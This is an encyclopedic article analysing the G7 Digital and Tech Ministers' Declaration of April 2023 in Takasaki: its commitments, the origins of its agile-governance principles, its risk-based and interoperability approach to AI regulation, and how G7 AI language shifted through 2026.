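# The G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Declaration of April 2023 (Takasaki, Gunma)

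## The Takasaki meeting and the kind of document it produced

The G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Declaration is a statement on digital policy that the Group of Seven (G7) adopted on 30 April 2023 in Takasaki, a Japanese city about 100 km northwest of Tokyo. It has 59 paragraphs and five annexes. Most of it concerns data, networks, the internet and competition, while ten paragraphs and one annex deal with artificial intelligence. Those ten paragraphs include a plan for talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content). Within weeks, the plan led to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI.

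The G7 consists of France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an informal bloc with no charter or secretariat. That leaves a great deal to the presidency, which passes to another member every January. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains in *The G7* that the country in the chair sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and prepares the leaders' summit through working-level talks and ministerial meetings. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, do much of the drafting and bargaining. Japan held the presidency in 2023, and the ministry planned for 15 ministerial meetings that year around the Hiroshima summit on 19 to 21 May.

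Takasaki was one of the 15 meetings. Ministers at such a meeting settle what they can and pass the result to the leaders, who may adopt it, change it or leave it alone. In paragraph 56 the ministers only "encourage the G7 Leaders to take note of our discussions". In 2023 the leaders did more than take note. Their communiqué of 20 May approved a new body on data flows and directed ministers to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, according to *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Ministers' work does not always reach a leaders' communiqué, and the summits of 2025 and 2026 both ended without a joint one. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Digital Agency, records that the digital ministers had adopted a declaration in Paris in May 2026.

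### Who met, and about what

Three Japanese ministers shared the chair: Kono Taro (digital transformation), Matsumoto Takeaki (internal affairs and communications) and Nishimura Yasutoshi (economy, trade and industry).

Some of the visiting delegates were junior ministers or officials. The official attendance list, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Ｇ７群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合出席者*, includes Volker Wissing, the federal digital and transport minister, for Germany and Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital transition, for France. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, represented the EU. Italy sent a vice minister, Valentino Valentini, and Britain a junior minister, Paul Scully. Canada sent a senior civil servant, Francis Bilodeau, and the United States sent Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy.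 The declaration represents all the members equally, but the rank of each delegate suggests how much political importance each government gave the meeting.

India, Indonesia and Ukraine attended as guests, as did five international organisations: the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union, the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD, a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, is important to the declaration's paragraphs on AI. The guests joined the discussion, but "we" in the declaration refers only to the G7.

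The G7 Digital and Tech Ministers (2023) arranged their text under six themes, with an opening and a closing section around them:

| Theme | Paragraphs | Annexes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows | 9–13 | 1: vision and priorities for "data free flow with trust" |
| Secure and resilient digital infrastructure | 14–21 | 2: vision for networks beyond 5G; 3: action plan on infrastructure |
| Internet governance | 22–29 | 4: action plan for an open internet |
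| Emerging and disruptive technologies | 30–38 | none |
| Responsible AI and global AI governance | 39–48 | 5: action plan on interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI |
| Digital competition | 49–54 | none |

AI takes up more paragraphs of the declaration than any other theme, but the hosts emphasized data most. The ministers endorsed a new "Institutional Arrangement for Partnership", in which governments and outside experts would work on letting data cross borders without loss of privacy or security. Japan's Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) highlights this as the first agreement on an international framework with a permanent secretariat for that purpose. The ministers also set out a shared vision for networks in the 2030s and promised to help extend secure submarine cable routes. They opposed any fragmentation of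 the internet, condemned government shutdowns of it, and planned a collection of existing practices against disinformation. They also planned an autumn summit of competition enforcers and policymakers.

In *April 30th Press Conference*, Kono presented the results in much the same order of importance. He discussed generative AI last, largely as another reason to get the rules on data right.

### Legal status, and how to read the verbs

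The declaration creates no legal duties. The G7 has no treaty or constitution, as The Canadian Encyclopedia notes, and even its leaders' communiqués are non-binding. No parliament ratified the Takasaki text, which sets no penalty for non-compliance. Its commitments are political and vary in strength, and the verb is usually the quickest guide to how strong each one is.

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) is the closest thing to a dictionary for this language. Researchers in the University of Toronto programme have scored G7 members on how well they keep their promises since 1996. Under the manual, a passage counts as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future and binding on the members themselves. The parts of the declaration that concern AI rely mainly on five verbs.

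*Endorse* is the firmest verb. In paragraph 48 the ministers endorse the action plan in Annex 5, and so give their governments' backing to a programme of work. The Toronto manual counts "endorse" as a commitment, but places it on the weak side in its finer grading.

*Reaffirm* signals that the ministers are repeating an earlier promise. In paragraph 42 they "reaffirm our commitment to promote human-centric and trustworthy AI", based on the OECD's principles. This also counts as a commitment and is graded weak, because repeating a promise requires nothing new. The words after the verb also matter. In paragraph 45 the ministers reaffirm that AI rules "should be" human-centric and risk-based, which is more a shared opinion about good regulation than a promise to pass any.

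*Recognise* usually introduces a statement of fact or priority. At the start of paragraph 46, the ministers recognise that AI is developing rapidly and could have significant effects on society. A government can sign that statement without having to do anything further. The manual excludes the similar phrase "recognize the importance" from its count.

*Acknowledge the need* is harder to classify. In paragraph 34 the ministers "acknowledge the need for agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". The phrase is not in the manual's lists. In an older edition, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), the most similar phrases ("need to address", "we emphasize the need") count as commitments only sometimes, depending on context. The natural reading is that the ministers agreed such frameworks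 were needed but did not commit to providing them. The "five principles for AI governance" reported in the press come from this weakly worded sentence.

*Plan to* is also missing from the lists, though the similar "intend to" counts as a commitment. The ministers use it in paragraph 47, where they "plan to convene future G7 discussions on generative AI", and in paragraph 53 for the competition summit. The summit plan has a date, "the fall of 2023", so anyone could check it. The generative AI plan has no date, only a list of topics that the talks "could include". The Digital Agency's summary made the AI plan sound firmer by saying that the ministers "agreed to convene" the talks "as soon as possible", words that do not appear in the declaration. The generative AI plan led to much more than the summit plan did.

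The verbs predict to some extent what governments then do, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) sorts leaders' promises into strong and weak by their wording. Across 21 scored commitments from the 1996 summit, members' compliance averaged 78% for the strong ones and 60% for the weak ones. The averages for 2025 are 78% and 35%, but the method set out in the Toronto manual halves the score of every weak commitment as a penalty for low ambition. Without the penalty, the weak average must be about 70%, which removes most of the gap. The manual also cites a study by John Kirton and Jessica Rapson of more than 200 G20 commitments, in which the strength of the verb was the best predictor of compliance among the factors they tested. All these figures come from leaders' summits, so for a ministers' text they justify little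 more than reading the verbs with care.

### What the G7 had done on AI since 2016

In paragraph 39, the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers describe their earlier work on AI: "In 2016, we initiated an international discussion on AI principles." They say this discussion helped lead to the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, and that in 2020 the G7 supported the launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative for practical AI projects.

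The 2016 event was a meeting of G7 information and communications ministers in Takamatsu, again under a Japanese presidency. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, presented eight principles for AI development, including human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. She told reporters that her colleagues had generally supported further discussion, according to The Japan Times (2016). Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation by an official of Takaichi's old ministry, describes slightly firmer support. In this account, Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead international talks toward guidelines on AI research and development, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", and the other countries agreed.

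The G7 ministers agreed to discuss AI in 2016 but adopted no AI principles. The archive page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, lists the AI paper as "distributed material", separately from the charter and the joint declaration. The ministry's press release at the time, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), uses "agreed" for most of the results but only "Japan proposed" for AI. So "we initiated" is fair if it means that Japan raised the subject and nobody objected.

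Work on the subject continued. By July 2017, a Japanese expert group had turned the eight principles into draft guidelines with nine. That September the G7 ministers, meeting in Turin, declared a shared vision of "human-centric A.I." and, in an annex, traced the debate back to Takamatsu. A month later the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris. According to the timeline in Teramura and Iida's *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025), the OECD's member governments adopted their recommendation in May 2019 and GPAI started in June 2020.

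Most of this testimony comes from Japanese officials, who have an obvious interest in the story; Iida has since become chair of the OECD's digital policy committee. It establishes the order of events and a good deal of contact between the two bodies, but not how much of the OECD's wording goes back to Takamatsu. The phrase "helped pave the way" would fit almost any answer to that question. The practical effect in 2023 is clearer, since the ministers in Takasaki could adopt the existing OECD principles by reference as a common base for trustworthy AI instead of negotiating their own.

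### Spring 2023

Several presidencies had worked on the data agenda before the Takasaki meeting, but generative AI was a much newer topic. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Later in March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, used an open letter to ask laboratories to pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

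Governments were reacting in different ways, some of them in the week of the meeting, as Reuters reported in *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (The Jakarta Post, 2023). Italy, a G7 member, had taken ChatGPT offline in March while it investigated a possible breach of personal data rules, and other European privacy regulators had also opened inquiries. Italy lifted its ban on Friday 28 April, the day before the ministers met. On the Thursday, EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft of the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence, which included copyright measures for generative systems. The agreement followed a call for world leaders to hold a summit on controlling the technology.

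Vestager told Reuters that the EU would have a political agreement on its rules before the end of the year. The Japanese host government, by contrast, had pledged to support the adoption of AI by industry and the public sector, and on the Friday Nishimura said he hoped the G7 would agree on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation".

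## The five principles and where they came from

Nishimura got his word "agile" into paragraph 34 of the declaration, the source of the "five principles", as a description of how new technology should be governed. The paragraph is under the heading "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in Innovating Society and Economy", among paragraphs on semiconductors, the metaverse and the right to repair. The theme on responsible AI begins five paragraphs later and relies on the OECD's principles instead.

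### How four principles became five

In paragraph 34, the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers note the benefits of rapid innovation and conclude that governments also have to think about how to govern digital technology, including its misuse. They acknowledge the need for governance that is agile (quick to change), "more distributed" (shared among several bodies) and multi-stakeholder (open to the people it affects). The purpose of such governance is to put four principles into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation": the rule of law, due process, democracy and respect for human rights.

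Kyodo's *G-7 ministers agree on 5 principles to govern AI, emerging tech* reported on Saturday 29 April, before the declaration was published, that ministers had agreed on five principles for emerging technologies such as AI, with innovation as the fifth. It said that a communiqué would follow at the end of the meeting. A day later, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which Nishimura headed, gave the same list in its press release, *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023), and used the phrase "five principles of agile governance". The match suggests that reporters got the number from a ministry briefing, though neither text confirms this.

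Not every summary of the declaration counts five principles. Japan's Digital Agency, a co-host, summarised the same theme with a line about innovation-friendly governance and no list. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure* includes the sentence under emerging technologies, also without numbering.

The ministry's version changes the meaning slightly by listing innovation as an equal principle, when the declaration treats it as something to make use of while upholding the four principles. The label also swaps means and ends, since the ministers wanted agile governance for the sake of the other principles. The Kyodo headline changed the meaning further by putting AI first, so readers could easily mistake the list for the G7's principles on AI. Paragraph 34 does apply to AI as one of many emerging technologies, but the list does not appear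 in the paragraphs specifically about AI.

### A proposal that began in the ministry

Paragraphs 34 and 35 both credit a Taskforce on Governance for a Digitalized Society, which, according to METI, consisted of experts and industry representatives from G7 countries. Its document, *Governance Principles for a Society based on Cyber Physical Systems*, supplied some of the declaration's language. Both texts mention "climate change, pandemics, and the effects of aging populations", and both present human-centred, sustainable and resilient societies as a goal. The Taskforce's document has eleven numbered headings, so the number five does not come from the Taskforce.

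The Taskforce presented its recommendations at the Digital Transformation Summit on 28 April, the day before the ministers met. METI and the Japanese centre of the World Economic Forum held the summit in Ikaho, in the same prefecture as Takasaki, for an invited audience of about 100, as planned in METI's *Digital Transformation Summit (DX Summit) to Be Held* (2023). Kono missed one session because of parliamentary business, so a robot modelled on him opened it with a speech against rules that still depended on fax machines and floppy disks.

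In paragraph 35 the ministers acknowledge "the call of the multistakeholder community" at this summit. METI had planned that call for months. *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 18 回 議事録* (2022), the minutes of the 28 December 2022 meeting of METI's study group on new governance models, sets out the plan. An official explained that the project ultimately aimed for an agreement among G7 ministers. He said a proposal built up from the private sector would have more legitimacy and better content than one from government alone. The World Economic Forum and Habuka Hiroki, a member of the study group, had already written a draft for the Taskforce to discuss. Habuka told his colleagues that it condensed three years of their debates.

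Those debates had produced a series of reports called *Governance Innovation*. The first, METI (2020), argued that companies have to help build the rules because they are the ones who turn laws written in ordinary language into code. The second, METI (2021), introduced the definition of agile governance that the ministry still uses: a cycle of risk analysis, goal-setting, system design, operation, evaluation and improvement, which everyone concerned runs continuously and fast. METI (2022) then explained how to put the cycle into practice. Japan was also promoting the idea abroad through Agile Nations, a seven-country group whose creation Britain had led.

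The ministers thus received their ministry's own idea as outside advice, but the Taskforce's text did change between December and April. Habuka's draft had headings on judicial review of due process and on a global rule of law, and the final version has neither. It opens with the potential of the technology, refers to "proactive and voluntary governance" by companies, and limits the courts mainly to providing remedies. The minutes and the final text don't record who asked for these changes, but all of the changes made the document easier for governments and companies to accept.

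### Architectural power and due process

The Taskforce writes about cyber-physical systems, which are networks of systems that gather data, process it with algorithms and act on the physical world. Its examples include smart cities, self-driving cars, medical care and automated government services. Its argument has five steps.

1. The people who design such systems hold "architectural power", which they exercise through code and physical design instead of through commands. An online form with no box for a person's circumstances can prevent that person from reporting them, and no official has to refuse anything. Once a whole society runs on connected systems, nobody can avoid this power by staying offline.

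2. The rule of law exists to control power, so it should control this kind too, whether a government or a company holds it. Code, algorithms and physical features therefore need what the Taskforce calls "legitimate reason", consistent with human rights.

3. A law gets its legitimate reason from a fair procedure. People can argue about it while legislators are making it and challenge it in court afterwards. That is due process, and the designers of these systems need an equivalent.

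4. The equivalent cannot be a single hearing or a single approval, because the systems are too complex and change too quickly for anyone to foresee all the risks. Operators should instead keep assessing the consequences themselves, listen to the people affected, and update the design.

5. Operators will not do this reliably out of goodwill. The Taskforce therefore wants assurance schemes, which check the systems or the organisations behind them, along with sanctions, liability rules and legal remedies. Its options include strict liability, under which an operator pays for harm without any proof of fault, and deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold off while a company cooperates and repairs the problem. People whom the operator wrongly left out of the process should have a right to a remedy.

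The first three steps are persuasive. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, in which a procedure that used to restrain the powerful from outside becomes partly self-assessment. METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025) takes this furthest by claiming that practising agile governance properly "largely overlaps" with due process. Whether this is true depends heavily on the fifth step, because liability and the courts give an operator a reason to assess itself honestly. Without them, it could run the whole cycle and change nothing that matters. The declaration includes the fourth step, in the word "agile", but none of the fifth step's mechanisms beyond a general reference to "legal frameworks".

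### The principles in a benefits office

Suppose an agency uses software to decide housing benefit claims. The software compares each claim with bank and employment records and stops payment when it finds signs of undeclared income.

The rule of law requires the software to apply the legal test. If the test in the statute depends on what a household earned, but the code measures how closely the household resembles past fraud cases, the agency has in effect changed the law without telling anyone. Due process gives the claimant notice, a reason specific enough to respond to, and a reviewer who can restore the payment. In the Taskforce's view, the agency must also look for wrongly stopped payments without waiting for complaints, and then correct the code.

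Democracy applies to the threshold at which the agency stops a payment. A low threshold catches more fraud but cuts off more honest people. Setting it is a political choice that a software team can easily make by accident, so legislators and claimants' organisations need to see it before the launch, probably with an expert to explain it. Respect for human rights covers the privacy of the bank records and whether wrongful stops fall more often on, say, disabled people or migrants. Innovation is the reason to have the system. Honest claimants might get their money in a day instead of a month, and the same records could help the agency find people who never claimed benefits they were entitled to.

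This is a useful checklist, and an agency that went through it seriously would avoid some bad mistakes. It is less useful when two items conflict. Suppose a new model would halve the number of wrongful stops, but nobody could explain its individual decisions. The opportunities of innovation are a reason to adopt the new model, due process is a reason to keep the old one, and human rights could be a reason for either. Paragraph 34 doesn't rank the principles or name anyone to settle the matter, so it is compatible with adopting the new model, keeping the old one, or scrapping the software.

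### Would fixed rules do better?

Defenders of agile governance reply that precise rules would be worse, because writing them requires already knowing the right answer. METI's example is driver-assistance systems. The law requires the driver to watch the road and step in when the system behaves unexpectedly. But research in cognitive science suggests that people are less attentive when a machine shares the task, and that even trained baggage inspectors miss dangerous items when those items are very rare. Punishing the driver therefore does little for safety. Detailed rules for manufacturers are also hard to write, because nobody yet knows the right interface, and a design that looks promising today could turn out to be harmful. Making manufacturers pay for every accident might stop them from developing these systems.

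This is a good argument about cars, but it is weaker for the benefits office, where much of the right answer is old and stable. The agency should tell people why their money has stopped and let them appeal to somebody independent, and these rules do not go out of date when it changes its software.

Members of METI's own study group had noticed the problem. According to the minutes, one member said that lawyers have traditionally wanted due process to protect people from arbitrary power and from surprise. Rules that change too often threaten the protection from surprise. A claimant whom the software turns down in March might have passed under April's version, and could not have known that in advance. Another member doubted that agility and broad participation fit together, and was told that there is a trade-off between them. Someone else asked what happens when everybody in a consultation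 defers to its most powerful member. The answer was that the draft report did not yet deal with this adequately.

The best reply in the minutes is that different layers of rules should change at different speeds: a constitution slowly, guidelines faster, and code as fast as the experts need. For the benefits office, that would mean setting the right to reasons and an appeal in statute while engineers keep improving the model. This answers much of the worry about surprise. Paragraph 34 doesn't include this distinction and applies "agile" to both governance and legal frameworks.

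Participation is harder to defend. METI concedes that it is difficult to decide who counts as affected. Its solution is to let operators choose provisionally and go ahead, on the grounds that anyone they leave out can go to court later. But a participant in the 2022 meeting had already questioned whether courts could grant relief based on such abstract ideas. Even if they could, a family might miss its rent long before it got a remedy.

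### After Takasaki

The ministers also acknowledged "the need for a possible common approach", based on the Taskforce's input. This was a minimal acknowledgement. In its September 2025 account, METI dropped the word "possible" and said the ministers had agreed on the need for a common approach. The account includes no later G7 step towards one. The members later wrote joint texts on AI, but through the separate plan for talks on generative AI in paragraph 47.

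METI kept working on the idea. Its 2025 report develops the Taskforce's fifth step into proposals for Japanese law: strict liability with an exemption for risks that a careful search could not have found, deferred prosecution agreements, and certification of organisations as well as products. Much of this is tentative, and the ministry repeatedly attributes the bolder suggestions to members of its study group.

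Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the voluntary guidance of April 2024, also adopt agile governance, recommending the same cycle of analysis, design and evaluation to companies that develop or use AI. METI mentions the guidelines as part of a trend that makes its approach more important. However, they are poor evidence for the influence of paragraph 34, because the ministry had been recommending the cycle since 2021 and would probably have done so without the G7. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but METI does not include it among the developments listed in the introduction to its report four months later.

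## Risk-based rules and interoperability between national systems

The G7 governments came to Takasaki with different plans for regulating AI, and their ministers did not try to merge them. In paragraphs 41 to 46 of the declaration, they describe what good AI rules have in common, accept that each member will choose its own, and rely on shared technical standards to limit the problems these differences cause. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, Nishigata, an official at Japan's communications ministry, describes interoperability as the focus of the G7 working group on AI. Interoperability means that different national rules can work together, so that a company can use evidence it prepared for one country in another.

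### What "risk-based" rules out

Risk-based regulation is stricter for uses of technology that could do more harm, so a surgical robot faces more rules than a spam filter. In paragraph 45 the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers reassert that AI policy should be "risk-based and forward-looking", though they do not explain the second term. They want to keep conditions favourable for building and using AI while reducing the risks, and they want policy to be human-centric and to rest on democratic values, including human rights and privacy. In paragraph 46 they add that rules should suit the context of use, which includes geography, sector and culture.

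Almost any AI law would pass this test. It excludes a law that applies the same rules to spam filters and surgical robots, but no G7 government was proposing one.

The members also meant different things by "risk-based". Habuka, who had helped to draft the Taskforce's principles, warned about this in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's planned law sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by purpose. Under the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), risk instead depends on how likely each particular system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

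A supermarket chain might use a program to rank thousands of job applicants, while a family firm might use one but still read every CV. The EU would normally classify both programs as high-risk because of their purpose, but under NIST's framework the family firm could reasonably rate its own program much lower. Habuka concluded that the common meaning of "risk-based" may not go far beyond the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. That seems right, and it helps explain why all the G7 members could sign the declaration.

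Judging risk by context also works better for a program with one use than for a model with thousands. The EU faced this problem in its own law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the law regulates by their capabilities. The ministers in Takasaki left generative AI to the talks planned in paragraph 47 and did not say how the risk-based principle would apply to it.

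### How interoperability is supposed to help

In paragraph 43, the ministers recognise that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". Their answer is "tools for trustworthy AI", a broad term for regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques (ways of checking a system, such as audits). These tools can make assessments comparable. For example, two governments might disagree about how much bias is acceptable in a hiring program. If they accept the same way of measuring bias, a company can measure it once and each regulator can apply its own limit.

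The ministers expect standards to come from standards development organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through "private sector-led" processes. In paragraph 44 they commit to supporting participation by small companies, start-ups, academics and wider society. This support matters because large companies can more easily spare staff for years of committee meetings.

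Habuka pointed out that the G7 plan did not address the link between standards and regulation, a concern that proved justified. Following a standard saves a company little if the regulator won't accept it as evidence of compliance.

### The disagreement behind the wording

*Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa, 2025), written with Japanese government support, makes the fullest case for the flexible governance that Nishimura wanted. Ichikawa argues that most Japanese businesses follow government guidelines without the threat of penalties, so the government can avoid rigid laws that might hold back innovation. Where AI could endanger life, as in driving or medicine, the government can change the rules for that sector. Ichikawa concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that malicious actors ignore them. The argument is therefore strongest for Japan and for large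 companies, and does not easily apply to countries where businesses are less willing to follow government guidance.

Vestager was defending a binding law, the AI Act. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says existing law is not enough because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment. The Act is meant to make up for this by placing duties on the developer before the sale. The approach's weakness is that legislators have to decide in advance which uses are dangerous and what a developer must do about each.

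Barrot, the French minister, took a position between the two. "Pausing [AI development] is not the right response," he said, according to the Taipei Times. He wanted innovation to continue, but within guardrails set by democracies. He added that France would provide some exceptions for small developers under the EU law.

Five days before the declaration, Tech7 (2023), a group of technology industry associations from G7 countries, asked governments to respect industry-led standards, especially those of ISO and the IEC, and not to mandate or restrict specific technologies. It also wanted shared terms for AI risk and supported cross-border "sandboxes", in which companies test products under regulators' supervision. The declaration includes the private sector's role in standards but not the sandboxes.

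Vestager said before the agreement that it showed "we are definitely not alone in this", but the other G7 members shared the EU's vocabulary much more than its approach to legislation. Habuka counted only the EU and Canada as supporters of comprehensive, binding rules, and Japan, Britain and the United States as preferring guidance for particular sectors. The Takasaki wording allowed both groups to keep their plans. Canada's bill later lapsed in January 2025.

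### The five points of Annex 5

In paragraph 48 the ministers endorse an action plan, which the G7 published as Annex 5. It has five points:

1. The members support interoperable tools as a way to build trust in AI and encourage responsible innovation.
2. They resolve to raise awareness of international AI standards, help more people take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption.
3. They "endeavor to promote dialogue" through a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, with experts and innovators from G7 members.
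4. They welcome work on metrics and tools with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. They also intend to cooperate more on future policy needs, including those from generative AI.
5. They seek to help developing and emerging economies adopt the OECD AI Principles, and welcome efforts to make AI rules interoperable around the world.

The plan contains no deadlines, budget or targets, and makes no member responsible for any of the work. It has no measure of when the G7 would have raised enough awareness. The workshop is the easiest promise to check, since it either took place or did not, but the word "endeavor" makes the commitment weak.

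Some press reports described a firmer agreement. Nikkei Asia's *G-7 ministers agree to ‘five principles’ for assessing AI risks*, published during the meeting, said the G7 had agreed to a plan for uniform standards. Nikkei expected the standards to require companies to store their training data, and the ministers' statement to call for human supervision of AI. Neither is in the declaration or the annex. But Nikkei accurately described the purpose, which was to let each country keep its own regulations while preventing methods of assessing risk from diverging.

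### One hiring tool, two markets

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, with customers in Germany and Japan.

In the EU the software is high-risk, and the Commission gives CV-sorting as an example. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to manage risks, control the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, describes these duties as unchanged by this year's amendments. The company's current duties are lighter. If the product includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, they have had a right since August 2026 to know that they are dealing with AI. The EU has also banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, so a feature that scores an applicant's mood on video is probably already illegal.

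Japan requires no comparable assessment. Its 2025 AI law contains no new regulations or penalties, according to Ichikawa. Under the law, businesses should cooperate with government measures, and the government can analyse cases where AI has infringed people's rights and can issue guidance. The company can follow the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, and existing laws still apply.

Suppose a Japanese customer asks for proof that the software does not discriminate. Without a link between the two systems, the company has to write a second set of documents using the terms of the Japanese guidelines. A mapping between the frameworks would save much of this writing by showing which EU document addresses which Japanese recommendation. A shared standard could save more, because both sides would accept the same test method and the same audit of how the company manages risk. In either case, the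 company would still have to test the software on Japanese applicants, whose CVs look different and who may face different kinds of discrimination.

The compliance cost at stake is modest for one product. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate that complying with the EU rules costs €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. Interoperability would save only part of that. A European seller gains little because Japan requires so little. A Japanese seller would gain more if the EU accepted evidence the seller had already prepared under Japan's guidelines.

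This difference helps explain Japan's interest in the subject. Ichikawa writes that Japan cannot set standards through market power like the United States or lead global standardisation like the EU. It therefore tries to get the others to agree on core principles that its own system can work with.

### Standards, mappings and a missing workshop

Three weeks later in Hiroshima, the leaders took up part of the plan by calling for the development and adoption of international technical standards for AI, according to Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023). In the G7 (2023) statement of 1 December, the digital ministers again stressed interoperability and accepted that approaches may vary. They did not mention the workshop from Annex 5, and there is no clear public record that it took place.

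The OECD's comparisons are the best evidence that interoperability is possible. Its *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* found that all the risk-management frameworks it examined followed a similar, sometimes functionally equivalent, process. An OECD expert group had planned to map frameworks from ISO, NIST, the EU and others onto a common structure. More recent OECD guidance on due diligence for AI serves partly to match terms across frameworks. For instance, "define" in one OECD framework corresponds to "identify" in the guidance and "map" in NIST's framework.

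That is useful to a compliance department, but it leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved, because two regulators can follow the same steps and still disagree about whether the company may sell its product.

In 2024 NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute also published two "crosswalks" between the US framework and the Japanese guidelines, the first matching their terms and the second their content. Both frameworks are voluntary, so the crosswalks help companies but don't determine what a regulator will accept.

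ISO and the IEC also published international standards on AI in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February, adapts a general risk management standard to AI, according to an OECD summary. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. The Takasaki declaration deserves little credit for either, because the first came out before the ministers met and the second followed years of work.

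### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The EU's experience shows why the link that Habuka found missing matters. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023, just after the Takasaki meeting, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers some of the same ground but does not by itself give a system this legal presumption.

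The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the law in mid-2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Most of the rest of the Act now applies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments were largely cosmetic and only bought time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. The postponement did not bring the EU's rules much closer to Japan's. Sellers of hiring software face a smaller difference between the two only until the EU's hiring rules take effect in December 2027.

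Japan kept its earlier approach. In February 2024 a team from the governing party proposed notification and reporting duties for companies with advanced AI systems, but the 2025 law did not include them. Ichikawa suggests that even the stricter proposal was meant less to reduce risks in Japan than to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws.

The United States changed direction more sharply. President Trump's second administration revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance strongly criticised European digital and AI regulation at a summit in Paris. By June, Ichikawa doubted the G7's future ability to promote cooperation on AI governance.

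In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, which includes all the G7 members, met in North Carolina and called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder innovation. The principles reported in Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) are milder than its headline. Under them, new rules should "address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections". The EU could accept that wording, since the Commission says the AI Act fills such a gap. Still, the G7 ministers in Takasaki had balanced innovation against democratic values and human rights, while the G20 ministers mainly told governments to be careful about regulating.

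### From Takasaki to Paris

The G7's own language moved in a similar direction. The table compares the 2023 declaration with those the digital ministers adopted in Montréal in December 2025 and in Paris on 29 May 2026.

| Term | Takasaki 2023 | Montréal 2025 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centric, trustworthy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based | Yes | Yes | No |
| Democratic values | Yes | No | No |
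| Rule of law | Yes, on emerging technologies | No | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Only on protecting minors online |
| Interoperability between AI frameworks | Yes | No | No |
| OECD AI Principles | Yes | No | No |

Most of the 2023 terms had therefore disappeared before Paris. In the G7 (2025) declaration from Montréal, ministers still wanted to build trust through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches". Five months later, the G7 instead called its approach to risk "pro-innovation", and its main adjectives for AI were "secure, responsible and trustworthy".

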